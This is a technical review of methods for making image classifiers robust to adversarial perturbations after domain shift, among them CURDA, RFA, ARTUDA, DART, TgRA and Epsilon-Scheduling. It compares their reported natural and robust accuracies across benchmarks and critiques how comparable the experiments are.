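One remedy is to train adversarially on the source images and hope that the robustness carries over. Another is to add the KL term from TRADES on the target images, since it needs no labels. *Robustified Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Chao and Yan, 2020) tested both remedies and a new method, CURDA. The adaptation methods were ADDA, which relies on a discriminator, and SRDC, which clusters the target images. The table shows natural accuracy on target images and robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. The perturbation budget was 0.3 for the handwritten digits of MNIST and USPS, and 0.031 for Office-31, a set of object photographs from Amazon, a webcam and a DSLR camera.

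| Training | MNIST → USPS, ADDA | MNIST → USPS, SRDC | Amazon → webcam, ADDA | Amazon → webcam, SRDC | Webcam → DSLR, ADDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 89.4 / 0.0% | 94.8 / 0.0% | 90.6 / 0.2% | 91.7 / 0.0% | 99.4 / 0.1% |
| Adversarial on source | 86.9 / 10.1% | 89.6 / 65.2% | 89.4 / 18.8% | 90.6 / 61.2% | 94.5 / 35.7% |
| Adversarial on source, KL term on target | 82.4 / 63.4% | 86.1 / 76.2% | 46.5 / 37.7% | 66.8 / 43.2% | 97.2 / 85.5% |
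| CURDA | 86.8 / 77.5% | 93.6 / 90.1% | 88.0 / 86.4% | 90.5 / 89.1% | 97.8 / 95.8% |

Very little source robustness transferred to the target domain with ADDA, but robust accuracy exceeded 60% on the same tasks with SRDC. The loss of robustness therefore depends heavily on how the adaptation method aligns the domains. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to small differences that remain after alignment, which an attacker can exploit.

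With ADDA, adding the KL term on target images halved natural accuracy from Amazon to webcam. For example, the model might give a natural picture of a 4 a probability of 60% for "4" and 40% for "9", and give the attacked copy 10% and 90%. The KL term falls to zero if the attacked copy moves to 60% and 40%, but also if the natural picture moves to 10% and 90%, which makes the model wrong on both. If the picture had a true label, the cross-entropy would rise from 0.51 to 2.30 in the second case, but target images have no labels. Zhang and colleagues' plots of the network's features show this happening, with natural and attacked 4s ending up among the 9s. Between webcam and DSLR images, where ordinary adaptation is nearly perfect, the KL term did no such damage.

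### Robust features from ImageNet models

An engineer without target labels can take robust features from a network already trained adversarially on ImageNet. Awais, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, first used such a network as the starting point for six adaptation methods. They tested it on VisDA-2017, where the source images are computer renderings and the target images are photographs, and attacked with 20 PGD steps and a budget of 3, presumably 3/255. With the MDD adaptation method, starting from the robust network raised robust accuracy from 4.0% to 39.5% and lowered natural accuracy from 72.2% to 67.7%. Much of the robustness survived even though adaptation updated the whole network on natural images. Similar training had erased almost all robustness in Shafahi and colleagues' experiments, though they attacked with a larger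 budget of 8/255.

Their method, robust feature adaptation (RFA), aims to recover the lost natural accuracy:

1. Start from an ImageNet network that had adversarial training with a small budget of 1.
2. Pass a batch of natural source and target images through this network and through one of four more strongly trained "teacher" networks, picked at random.
3. At several layers, compute for each network how similar every image's features are to those of every other image in the batch. This gives two tables of similarities, G_S for the network in training and G_T for the teacher.
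4. Update the network to lower CE + DA + α · Σ ‖G_T − G_S‖² / b², where b is the batch size and the sum runs over the layers.

The network therefore learns which images have similar features in the teacher, without having to copy the features themselves. RFA reached 72.9% natural and 47.7% robust accuracy with the similarity tables, while copying the features directly with a squared distance reached only 64.2% and 8.3%.

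The weight α controls the balance between natural and adversarial accuracy. In the next table, the row for α = 1,000 comes from the main VisDA-2017 results, and the other rows come from a separate sweep of α.

| α | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 73.62% | 46.36% |
| 1,000 | 72.90% | 47.66% |
| 5,000 | 70.31% | 47.27% |

Awais and colleagues conclude that raising α lowers natural accuracy and raises robustness. The trade-off is poor between α = 500 and α = 5,000, where the model loses 3.3 points of natural accuracy and gains 0.9 points of robust accuracy, most of it by α = 1,000.

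RFA needs no adversarial images during adaptation, but it depends on earlier adversarial training. When Awais and colleagues kept the robust teachers but started from an ordinary ImageNet network, robust accuracy was 7.6%, compared with 40.6% when they started from a robust one. With DANN as the adaptation method, adding the teachers to a robust start lowered natural accuracy from 65.8% to 65.3% and robust accuracy from 38.2% to 34.1%.

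Robust features can even improve natural accuracy in the new domain if the perturbation budget used in pre-training is very small. A version of RFA designed for this purpose raised MDD's natural accuracy on VisDA-2017 from 72.2% to 79.4%.

### Fixed anchors from the source domain

CURDA keeps the KL term but prevents attacked images from dragging natural ones into the wrong class. It first trains a network adversarially on labelled source images, then freezes it. The frozen network's features for the source images serve as anchors while a second network adapts to the target domain. For a target image and a source anchor at distance D, the loss is

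- ½ · D² if they belong to the same class
- ½ · max(0, m − D)² if they belong to different classes

where m is a margin. With m = 10 and D = 4, the loss is 8 for the same class and 18 for different classes, so training pulls the first pair together and pushes the second apart. Once an image is more than 10 away from an anchor of another class, that pair adds nothing to the loss. CURDA applies this loss to both the natural target image and its attacked copy. Since the anchors cannot move, both copies head for the same place instead of chasing each other.

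The class of a target image comes from a pseudo-label. CURDA uses only pseudo-labels with a confidence of at least 0.85 or 0.90, depending on the dataset. They come from the frozen source network at first, then from the adapting network once its predictions are stable.

When ADDA was used to adapt from Amazon to webcam images, removing the anchor loss lowered natural accuracy from 88.0% to 46.5% and robust accuracy from 86.4% to 37.7%. Removing the KL term lowered each by only about one percentage point. The anchor loss therefore provides nearly all the benefit, at least on that task.

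CURDA's robust accuracies were measured only with PGD and may be too high, so they need an independent check with AutoAttack. On this task, PGD changed only 1.6% of answers from right to wrong at a budget of 0.031, close to 8/255. Leading CIFAR-10 models lose about 21 points of accuracy at that budget, though the images and classes are different.

### Attacking target images without labels

An attacker without labels can still look for the perturbation that changes the model's output most. *Exploring Adversarially Robust Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lo and Patel, 2022) develops a training method that uses such attacks and compares several versions of it on VisDA-2017, with DANN as the adaptation method. It tests each version against FGSM, a single-step gradient attack, with a perturbation budget of 3.

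| Training | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 73.2% | 21.2% |
| Adversarial on source images | 62.9% | 27.1% |
| Adversarial on target images, with fixed pseudo-labels | 33.1% | 27.1% |
| Squared distance between outputs on natural and attacked target images | 51.3% | 26.0% |
| KL between those outputs | 67.1% | 35.0% |
| KL, with natural target images also aligned to the source | 73.0% | 39.4% |
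| KL, with natural target images and attacked source images added | 61.3% | 41.6% |
| KL, with natural target images added and one shared batch (ARTUDA) | 69.0% | 41.4% |

The choice of distance made a large difference. Aligning natural as well as attacked target images to the source improved both natural and adversarial accuracy. Lo and Patel explain that the prediction on the natural image serves as the label for its attacked copy, so a more accurate prediction improves training on that copy. Adding attacked source images raised adversarial accuracy by about two points but lowered natural accuracy by almost twelve.

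The last row is the final method, ARTUDA. Its loss is

CE( f(x_s), y_s ) + KL( f(x_t′), f(x_t) ) + DA( x_s, x_t ) + DA( x_s, x_t′ )

where x_t′ is the attacked target image. All three kinds of image share one batch, so the normalisation statistics for target images also include source images. Lo and Patel suggest that this passes on some of what the network learned from the source labels.

They hold f(x_t) constant when computing the update, so the KL term can pull the attacked prediction towards the natural one but doesn't directly move the natural prediction. This may be why their KL version lost only 6 points of natural accuracy, while the KL term in Zhang and colleagues' tests sometimes lowered it by over 40. The datasets and attacks also differ, so the comparison is loose.

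On VisDA-2017, ARTUDA had 65.5% natural accuracy and 44.3% robust accuracy under a stronger attack with three PGD steps, compared with 60.5% and 21.3% for adversarial training on source images. ARTUDA's robust accuracy fell to 27.3% under an attack that multiplies pixel values instead of adding to them, so its protection depends on the type of perturbation.

### Pseudo-labels and SRoUDA

Pseudo-labels did badly in Lo and Patel's comparison, which they attribute to wrong labels among them. SRoUDA, a method by Zhu and colleagues, is meant to correct such labels during training. According to *DART* (Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2024), one network labels the target images and a second is trained adversarially on them with the loss CE( f(x_t′), ŷ_t ), where ŷ_t is the pseudo-label. Training alternates between updating the second network and a meta-learning step that adjusts the labelling network.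 In general, if a round of training on the pseudo-labels makes the second network worse on images with known labels, such a step changes the labelling network so that it gives different pseudo-labels.

SRoUDA also hides random parts of the training images. Wang and colleagues left this step out when they compared SRoUDA with other methods, so that every method used the same image alterations. Their results therefore reflect the alternating training rather than the complete method, and may understate how well SRoUDA can perform.

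### DART's bound on robust error

DART starts from a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues about natural error, which holds for classification into two classes:

natural target error ≤ source error + ½ · d + γ

The divergence d measures how different the two domains are, based on disagreements between the available classifiers. Any two classifiers disagree on some fraction of source images and some fraction of target images, and d is twice the largest gap between these fractions over all pairs of classifiers. If some pair disagrees on 5% of source images and 25% of target images, and no pair has a larger gap, then d = 0.4. The ideal joint error γ is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single available classifier can achieve. If γ is large, no available classifier does well on both domains, and matching the domains' features won't help.

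Wang and colleagues prove a similar bound for robust error:

robust target error ≤ source error + max over attacked target images of [ d + 2γ ] + gap

1. The source error counts mistakes on natural source images, so a trainer can measure it directly.
2. The divergence d now compares source images with attacked target images. It needs no labels, and a discriminator can estimate it.
3. The ideal joint error γ also uses the attacked target images. It needs their labels, so nobody can compute it in this setting.
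4. The gap allows for the finite number of training images and shrinks as that number grows.

For example, if source error is 3%, the worst-case d is 0.4 and γ is 5%, robust target error is at most 53% (3% + 40% + 10%) plus the gap.

Training can't easily search for the ideal classifier at every step, so Wang and colleagues replace its error with that of the current classifier, which is at least as large. This gives

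robust target error ≤ 3 · source error + max over attacked target images of [ d + 2 · target error ] + gap

If the current classifier's error on attacked target images is 25%, the bound in the example rises to 9% + 40% + 50% = 99%, which guarantees almost nothing. The new bound is also nearly tautological, because its right-hand side includes twice the robust error on the target training images. It is useful as a guide to which quantities training should reduce.

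Computing the target error still requires labels, so DART uses pseudo-labels. Robust error is at most the share of images on which an attack can make the model's prediction differ from the pseudo-label, plus the share of pseudo-labels that are wrong. If the prediction matches the pseudo-label on 90% of attacked images and 80% of the pseudo-labels are right, robust accuracy is at least 70%. Raising either percentage by one point raises this lower bound by one point.

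### The training procedure

DART's loss follows the terms of the bound,

loss = CE( f(x_s), y_s ) + max over x_t′ of [ λ₁ · Ω( x_s, x_t′ ) + λ₂ · CE( f(x_t′), ŷ_t ) ]

where Ω estimates the divergence and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. With DANN, Ω is larger when the discriminator can more easily tell the two domains apart. The procedure is:

1. Train an ordinary DANN model, and use the version with the highest natural accuracy both as the starting point and as the source of pseudo-labels.
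2. Take a batch of source and target images. Perturb the target images with PGD so that they look less like source images and no longer match their pseudo-labels.
3. Keep the source images natural, or perturb them as well.
4. Update the discriminator and the classifier, and take the next batch.
5. At intervals, measure the classifier's natural accuracy on a small labelled set of target images. If it has improved, use the current classifier to produce new pseudo-labels.

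The perturbation in step 2 differs from ARTUDA's, which only tries to change the prediction and takes no account of the discriminator.

### The comparison on DomainRobust

Wang and colleagues also built DomainRobust, a benchmark with 46 pairs of source and target domains. The pairs come from five digit datasets, PACS, VisDA-2017 and Office-Home, which shows 65 kinds of everyday object as art, clip art, product pictures and photographs. They trained 29,700 models, including repeated runs and the hyperparameter search. The table gives average natural accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 2/255.

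| Method | Digits | Office-Home | PACS | VisDA-2017 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DANN, no defence | 69.9 / 53.4% | 57.4 / 0.4% | 81.1 / 3.6% | 73.0 / 0.0% |
| Adversarial training on source only | 71.5 / 61.7% | 49.7 / 29.9% | 65.7 / 47.0% | 36.2 / 28.5% |
| Adversarial training on fixed pseudo-labels | 73.8 / 68.6% | 52.7 / 39.8% | 82.0 / 69.6% | 77.7 / 69.6% |
| TRADES on fixed pseudo-labels | 73.9 / 69.4% | 53.0 / 40.6% | 82.7 / 71.1% | 76.6 / 69.1% |
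| ARTUDA | 74.3 / 70.3% | 54.6 / 37.1% | 74.6 / 58.1% | 58.9 / 46.2% |
| SRoUDA, without its masking | 73.7 / 68.8% | 51.3 / 38.7% | 76.1 / 64.0% | 64.7 / 51.2% |
| DART, natural source images | 78.3 / 74.4% | 56.4 / 39.6% | 85.5 / 72.6% | 78.4 / 71.3% |
| DART, attacked source images | 77.8 / 73.9% | 55.6 / 41.6% | 84.4 / 72.2% | 77.6 / 70.6% |

DART does far better than ARTUDA and SRoUDA on PACS and VisDA-2017, but so does plain adversarial training on pseudo-labels from an ordinary DANN model. DART with attacked source images beats TRADES trained on these pseudo-labels by 4.5 points of robust accuracy on digits and by 1.0 to 1.5 points on the other three datasets. In the harder direction of VisDA-2017, from renderings to photographs, DART with natural source images ties with adversarial training on fixed pseudo-labels at 57.5%.

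Some of DART's advantage comes from renewing the pseudo-labels. DART had 79.5% robust accuracy when adapting from photographs to sketches in PACS, but 75.4% when the pseudo-labels stayed fixed. When Wang and colleagues gave TRADES the same renewed labels, it reached 76.1%. On the three domain pairs where they tried this, DART with natural source images still led TRADES by 1.6 to 3.4 points, so attacking the domain alignment also seems to help.

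DART's natural accuracy exceeds that of undefended DANN on three of the four datasets. But DART also trains on target pseudo-labels and DANN doesn't, so the comparison doesn't show whether adversarial training lowers natural accuracy. A fair test would train one model on natural target images and another on attacked ones, using the same updated pseudo-labels for both. DomainRobust doesn't include the model trained on natural target images.

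The loss of natural accuracy is clearer at a larger perturbation budget. When adapting from photographs to art paintings, DART had a natural accuracy of 85.2% at a budget of 2/255 and 52.8% at 8/255, compared with 89.1% for undefended DANN. Its robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 28.1%, slightly below the 29.7% of TRADES trained on fixed pseudo-labels. DART lost much less when adapting from photographs to sketches, with 79.9% natural and 74.0% robust accuracy at 8/255.

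### Which results can be compared

The next table compares the methods. Its VisDA-2017 results are for adaptation from renderings to photographs, and its Office-31 results are averages over the six source and target pairs.

| Method and base | Dataset | Budget | Attack | Natural | Robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RFA, MDD | VisDA-2017 | 3 | PGD, 20 steps | 72.9% | 47.7% |
| RFA, DANN | VisDA-2017 | 3 | PGD, 20 steps | 65.3% | 34.1% |
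| ARTUDA, DANN | VisDA-2017 | 3 | PGD, 20 steps | 65.5% | 40.7% |
| RFA, CDAN | VisDA-2017 | 3 | PGD, 20 steps | 72.0% | 43.5% |
| ARTUDA, CDAN | VisDA-2017 | 3 | PGD, 20 steps | 68.0% | 43.6% |
| RFA, MDD | Office-31 | 3 | PGD, 20 steps | 84.2% | 74.3% |
| CURDA, SRDC | Office-31 | 0.031 | PGD, 40 steps | 87.1% | 83.8% |
| ARTUDA, DANN | VisDA-2017, DomainRobust | 2/255 | AutoAttack | 45.2% | 31.9% |
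| SRoUDA, DANN | VisDA-2017, DomainRobust | 2/255 | AutoAttack | 48.2% | 30.8% |
| DART, DANN | VisDA-2017, DomainRobust | 2/255 | AutoAttack | 69.5% | 57.5% |

The three DomainRobust rows are the only fully controlled comparison. RFA and ARTUDA are roughly comparable when they use the same adaptation method, although Lo and Patel seem to have taken RFA's figures from the original paper rather than rerunning it. ARTUDA is better with DANN, but with CDAN, another discriminator-based adaptation method, RFA is equally robust and its natural accuracy is four points higher. The two Office-31 rows differ in budget, adaptation method and data split, so they don't show that CURDA is better than RFA.

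ARTUDA does much worse in DomainRobust than in its own paper, although DomainRobust uses a smaller perturbation budget. Its natural accuracy with DANN drops from 65.5% to 45.2%, and its robust accuracy under 20 PGD steps drops from 40.7% to 32.5%. This may be because DomainRobust freezes the batch-normalisation layers, while ARTUDA depends on source and target images sharing batch-normalisation statistics. Training on fixed pseudo-labels does much better in DomainRobust, with 69.6% natural accuracy compared with 33.1% in Lo and Patel's ARTUDA paper. Each paper reports much lower accuracy for a rival approach than the other paper does, so a method's ranking may reflect how carefully the researchers set it up.

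### Labels, time and a single target domain

Every method could use the labelled source set and the whole target training set while it trained, so these experiments don't show how the methods would perform on a device that has only a stream of new images.

DomainRobust also uses labelled target images to choose settings, select the best model and decide when to renew DART's pseudo-labels. On PACS, it uses 20% of the target images for this, or about 330 to 790 images. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the results are an upper limit for users without such labels. A user with labels could also train on them, but no method in the comparison does.

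The training takes far longer than test-time adaptation. On PACS, DART runs for 25,000 updates after an equally long DANN stage. Each DART update uses 16 target images, with five attack steps on each. This adds up to 400,000 target images, counting repeats, so even in the largest PACS domain DART uses each training image about 170 times.

Each model in DomainRobust is trained for one known target domain. If the camera later returns to source conditions, a model trained only on the target may do badly. After adversarial training on pseudo-labelled target images from PACS, natural accuracy in the source domain averaged 52.2% and robust accuracy under PGD averaged 33.3%. DART kept these at 85.1% and 51.5% with natural source images, and at 86.0% and 68.7% with attacked source images. Attacking the source images too therefore preserved much more robustness in the source domain, and on PACS it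 lowered natural accuracy in the target domain by only about one point.

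## Adversarial retraining after deployment, without labels or source images

DART and competing methods need the labelled source images. An engineer who downloads a pretrained classifier often has neither those images nor labels for images from the new domain. Most such classifiers also received standard training, so they have little robustness to preserve. Bianchettin and colleagues tested whether such a model can become robust in a new domain using only unlabelled target images.

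The method uses two copies of the model. The teacher g stays non-robust and predicts the classes of natural target images. The student f starts from the same parameters and trains on attacked copies of those images, using the teacher's predictions in place of the missing labels.

### Two losses and a moving reference

The simplest label-free version of TRADES, which Bianchettin and colleagues call TRADES-U, changes only the accuracy term. Their own method, Teacher-guided Robust Adaptation (TgRA), changes the robustness term too:

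TRADES-U loss = KL( g(x) ‖ f(x) ) + β · max over x′ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

TgRA loss = KL( g(x) ‖ f(x) ) + β · max over x′ of KL( g(x) ‖ f(x′) )

In TRADES-U, the student's prediction on the attacked image has to match its own prediction on the natural image, whereas in TgRA it has to match the teacher's.

The difference matters because training changes the student. Write p = f(x), p′ = f(x′) and q = g(x), and let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the student's probabilities on x with respect to its parameters. With the attacked image held at its worst case, the chain rule gives

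gradient of KL( p ‖ p′ ) = J(x)ᵀ · ∂KL/∂p + J(x′)ᵀ · ∂KL/∂p′

gradient of KL( q ‖ p′ ) = J(x′)ᵀ · ∂KL/∂p′

The first gradient has an extra term, J(x)ᵀ · ∂KL/∂p, because the reference p also depends on the student's parameters. The weight β multiplies this term along with the rest.

A two-class example, which is not in the paper, shows the size of the effect. Suppose teacher and student both give the correct class 90% on a natural image, and an attack cuts the student's figure to 10%. Let the score be the log-odds of the correct class, ln( p/(1 − p) ), which is 2.2 on the natural image and −2.2 on the attacked one. Gradient descent then pushes the two scores as follows:

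| Term | Push on the natural score | Push on the attacked score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy term, both methods | 0 | 0 |
| Robustness term, TRADES-U | −0.40 | +0.80 |
| Robustness term, TgRA | 0 | +0.80 |

TRADES-U raises the attacked score but also lowers the natural one, since the two predictions can agree by both being wrong. The downward push is 2.4 with β = 6 and 4.7 with β = 12. The accuracy term is zero at the start because student and teacher agree. Once the natural prediction p falls below 90%, that term pushes back with a force of 0.9 − p, at most 0.9. The student can therefore lose correct natural predictions early in training, before the attacked predictions have improved. TgRA can still alter natural predictions, because both images pass through the same parameters, but its robustness term never rewards making them worse.

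Another way to remove the extra term is to treat f(x) as a constant when computing the update, as ARTUDA does. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, did this with "online targets", which use the current model's own prediction as the reference. They compared this method with one that uses fixed pseudo-labels from an ordinary classifier. With many unlabelled images, fixed labels gave clearly higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about the same on SVHN. This suggests that a drifting reference can do harm even when no gradient flows through it, although the fixed labels were also hard labels, unlike the online targets. Bianchettin and colleagues did not test TRADES-U with a constant f(x), so their experiments don't separate the effects of the extra gradient term and the drift.

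TgRA's teacher also changes slightly, because its normalisation layers keep adapting to the target images, while the derivation treats q as fixed. But the teacher doesn't learn from the student. Many other test-time methods set the teacher's parameters to a moving average of the student's. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* that errors still accumulate with this approach, mostly on sequences longer than researchers commonly test.

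A stable teacher can also be wrong, and TgRA then trains the student to give the wrong answer robustly. Uesato and colleagues measured the effect of wrong pseudo-labels on CIFAR-10, keeping 4,000 true labels in the training set. Robust accuracy stayed roughly level as the labelling model's error rose from 7% to 23%. Even at 48% error, it was 6.3 points higher than with the labelled images alone. TgRA has no true labels to compensate for the teacher's mistakes.

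### Results on CIFAR-10

Bianchettin and colleagues created a target domain by applying Gaussian noise, blur and colour changes together at severity 1 or 2, where 0 means no shift. They used a Wide ResNet with ordinary training as both teacher and student, and trained the student for 30 epochs (passes through the data) with five attack steps per image and an attack budget of 8/255.

In the main runs, the unlabelled target images were shifted copies of the CIFAR-10 training set, and the source model had already trained on that set with labels. A second set of runs used half of the test set as target images and the other half for evaluation. Each table cell gives natural accuracy, then robust accuracy under 20-step PGD.

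| Severity | β | TgRA, training images | TRADES-U, training images | TgRA, half the test set | TRADES-U, half the test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 | 88.22 / 46.39% | 79.06 / 45.50% | 73.46 / 28.54% | 66.42 / 13.70% |
| 0 | 12 | 87.89 / 47.47% | 66.65 / 39.32% | 74.20 / 32.24% | 47.72 / 16.10% |
| 1 | 6 | 78.19 / 40.23% | 71.66 / 36.02% | 57.14 / 21.76% | 54.36 / 4.68% |
| 1 | 12 | 77.50 / 41.13% | 61.92 / 34.94% | 56.36 / 25.64% | 33.96 / 7.70% |
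| 2 | 6 | 64.19 / 33.18% | 56.64 / 26.74% | 42.70 / 16.30% | 31.96 / 2.70% |
| 2 | 12 | 63.16 / 34.18% | 46.70 / 23.28% | 43.58 / 20.30% | 26.30 / 4.50% |

TgRA does better in every comparison in the table. In the main runs, doubling β barely changes TgRA's results but lowers both natural and robust accuracy for TRADES-U. Changing β is supposed to trade one kind of accuracy for the other, so losing both fits the predicted instability. It also suggests that β = 6 was already too high for TRADES-U. Bianchettin and colleagues didn't test a lower value on CIFAR-10, so the table may exaggerate the gap between the two methods at their best settings.

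The main runs are a poor model of deployment because they retrain on images the teacher was trained on. A network with ordinary training classifies nearly all of its own training images correctly, so at severity 0 the teacher's predictions are almost as good as true labels. Its predictions are probably also more accurate on shifted copies of those images than on shifted images it has never seen. When retraining uses half the test set instead, TgRA's natural accuracy is about 20 points lower than in the main runs and its robust accuracy about 14 points lower, at severity 2 and β = 12. TgRA keeps a large lead over TRADES-U but classifies fewer than half of the natural images correctly.

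Bianchettin and colleagues attribute this drop to having less data, 5,000 images instead of 50,000. But the teacher also had not seen these images before. Adapting on 5,000 of the training images would separate the two effects.

Their tables don't include the unadapted model, so it is hard to judge how much adaptation reduces natural accuracy. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 gives about 95%. After adapting on half the test set with no domain shift, natural accuracy is roughly 20 points lower than that, and robust accuracy reaches about 30%.

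### Results on ImageNet

The ImageNet runs avoid the problem of reused training images. The researchers adapted the models on one half of the validation set and tested them on the other, with the same attack budget in both stages. The table shows selected settings, including the main ones in which TRADES-U does better on at least one measure.

| Network and budget | Severity | β | TgRA | TRADES-U |
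| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 0 | 2 | 67.94 / 30.86% | 68.64 / 25.38% |
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 0 | 6 | 64.13 / 33.88% | 64.03 / 29.60% |
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 2 | 12 | 51.34 / 25.34% | 46.14 / 20.46% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 0 | 2 | 60.94 / 12.97% | 63.94 / 13.06% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 2 | 2 | 56.33 / 3.96% | 55.35 / 7.17% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 2 | 12 | 42.20 / 12.33% | 36.28 / 10.40% |
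| ViT-B/16, 2/255 | 0 | 6 | 71.92 / 39.34% | 67.03 / 40.08% |
| ViT-B/16, 2/255 | 0 | 8 | 71.70 / 39.62% | 66.01 / 40.37% |
| ViT-B/16, 2/255 | 2 | 12 | 64.13 / 32.65% | 53.25 / 30.14% |

Because the same β means something different in each loss, the fairest comparison is between settings with equal natural accuracy. For ResNet-50 with a budget of 2/255 and no shift, TgRA and TRADES-U both have 64% natural accuracy at β = 6, and TgRA's robust accuracy is 4.3 points higher. With a budget of 4/255, TgRA at β = 4 has 56.89% natural and 16.06% robust accuracy, while TRADES-U at β = 8 has 56.17% and 13.42%. TgRA is therefore more robust here too, but by much less than on CIFAR-10.

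At β = 2 and the larger budget, TRADES-U is the better choice. With no shift, its natural accuracy is 3 points higher and its robust accuracy is the same. At severity 2, its natural accuracy is 1 point lower and its robust accuracy is 3 points higher. This agrees with the derivation, since a small β also shrinks the extra gradient term. For the vision transformer, ViT-B/16, TRADES-U's robust accuracy is less than 1 point higher, while its natural accuracy is 5 or 6 points lower.

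Small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference because the paper's tables give one figure per setting with no measure of spread. CIFAR-10 runs that seem identical differ by up to 2.6 points between two of the tables.

When Bianchettin and colleagues raised the share of the ImageNet validation set used for adaptation from 50% to 90%, TgRA's robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from 16.84% to 20.90%, and natural accuracy stayed near 58%. At 2/255, robust accuracy peaked at 38.22% with an 80% share and fell to 34.56% with 90%.

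### Comparison with training on labels

Bianchettin and colleagues also retrained the same networks with true target labels, using four supervised methods. MART is a variant of TRADES that gives more weight to misclassified images, and DKL revises the KL term. All figures are for severity 2, with a perturbation budget of 2/255 on ImageNet.

| Method | Labels | CIFAR-10, training images | CIFAR-10, half the test set | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
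| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD adversarial training | yes | 66.51 / 32.23% | 37.10 / 1.84% | 53.28 / 18.55% |
| TRADES | yes | 48.43 / 25.92% | 33.62 / 9.18% | 47.32 / 18.44% |
| MART | yes | 30.69 / 16.51% | 36.34 / 7.74% | 16.99 / 1.26% |
| DKL | yes | 60.04 / 29.19% | 50.76 / 16.20% | 56.53 / 17.11% |
| TgRA | no | 62.10 / 31.45% | 43.58 / 20.30% | 53.76 / 24.42% |

TgRA is the most robust method in two of the three columns, and the researchers conclude that access to labels doesn't necessarily produce a better adaptation strategy. Overfitting may be one reason. With only 5,000 images, supervised training can make a model robust on those images but barely robust on others, and the teacher's soft probabilities may limit this overfitting.

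But the supervised runs look badly tuned. At severity 1 in the main CIFAR-10 setting, MART had 82.27% natural accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy, so that run failed and isn't a fair measure of the method. The settings also favour TgRA in the middle column, where its figures match those for β = 12 in the earlier table, while supervised TRADES and MART used β = 6. At β = 6, TgRA has 42.70% natural and 16.30% robust accuracy, and DKL, which uses labels, is just as robust with 8 points more natural accuracy. A more direct test of the value of labels would replace the teacher's predictions in TgRA's loss with labels and tune both versions equally.

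### How far the experiments resemble deployment

Thirty epochs over 50,000 images require 1.5 million image passes, each with five attack steps. A device that sees each image only once cannot do this, so the procedure counts as source-free adaptation, although Bianchettin and colleagues call it test-time adaptation. They also use synthetic, fixed shifts and leave changing domains to future work.

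The researchers attacked the finished student with PGD, another gradient attack (PGN), and Square Attack, but not with the full AutoAttack. PGD was the strongest of the three against TgRA on CIFAR-10. At severity 0 and β = 12, the student classified 47.47% of images correctly under PGD and 53.55% under Square Attack. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it might well have done better than PGD if vanishing gradients had weakened PGD. The result is therefore mild evidence that they didn't. For earlier defences, accuracy was about 3 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. A similar drop would not erase TgRA's 11-point lead on CIFAR-10 at severity 2, but it could change the order of methods with similar results on ImageNet.

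### Raising the budget gradually

Both TgRA and TRADES-U attack the student at the full perturbation budget from the first epoch. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) found that this can stop a non-robust model from learning its new task. Their experiments use labelled images and new classes, so the model faces a harder change than a domain shift but doesn't have to learn without labels.

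Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary pretrained networks for 50 epochs and recorded when natural validation accuracy first passed 5%. Without attacks, it did so almost at once. One network trained with a fixed attack budget of 4/255 took about 10 epochs on Caltech-256, 25 on a set of car models and more than 30 on a set of aircraft types. The correlation between longer delays and lower final accuracy was above 90%. A delay leaves less time to learn, but they don't claim that this is the only cause of the lower accuracy.

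Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, changes the training budget over time. For a target budget ε_g, the budget in epoch t is

- 0 before epoch 12
- ε_g · (t − 12)/25 from epoch 12 to epoch 37
- ε_g from epoch 37 onwards

With a target of 8/255, for example, the budget in epoch 22 is 3.2/255. The model first learns the task on natural images, then trains on attacks that gradually get stronger.

Ngnawé and colleagues add a third measure, expected robustness, which is the average accuracy over all budgets from 0 to ε_g. They measure accuracy at steps of 1/255, average each pair of neighbouring values, and then average the results. If accuracy is 80%, 70%, 60%, 45% and 30% at budgets from 0 to 4/255, expected robustness is (75 + 65 + 52.5 + 37.5)/4 = 57.5%. The next table gives natural accuracy, robust accuracy and expected robustness, averaged over six networks.

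| Dataset | Fixed, 4/255 | Scheduled, 4/255 | Fixed, 8/255 | Scheduled, 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft | 6.4 / 3.5 / 4.7% | 69.2 / 29.8 / 49.7% | 2.6 / 1.8 / 2.1% | 64.8 / 20.5 / 41.3% |
| Cars | 25.7 / 14.2 / 20.0% | 82.4 / 45.3 / 65.3% | 4.7 / 2.5 / 3.5% | 77.3 / 28.5 / 54.2% |
| Birds | 47.2 / 23.6 / 35.1% | 77.4 / 34.6 / 56.6% | 19.5 / 5.3 / 11.4% | 70.2 / 17.4 / 42.3% |
| Dogs | 46.0 / 18.8 / 32.0% | 70.8 / 21.5 / 45.6% | 20.0 / 5.7 / 12.0% | 59.0 / 8.6 / 30.1% |
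| Caltech-256 | 65.4 / 43.0 / 54.3% | 81.0 / 48.9 / 65.7% | 50.4 / 25.7 / 37.5% | 75.5 / 33.6 / 54.5% |

The schedule raises average natural and robust accuracy on every dataset, which means that much of the apparent trade-off between them came from the order of training. AutoAttack lowered the schedule's results by at most 1.2 points in the four cases where the researchers ran it.

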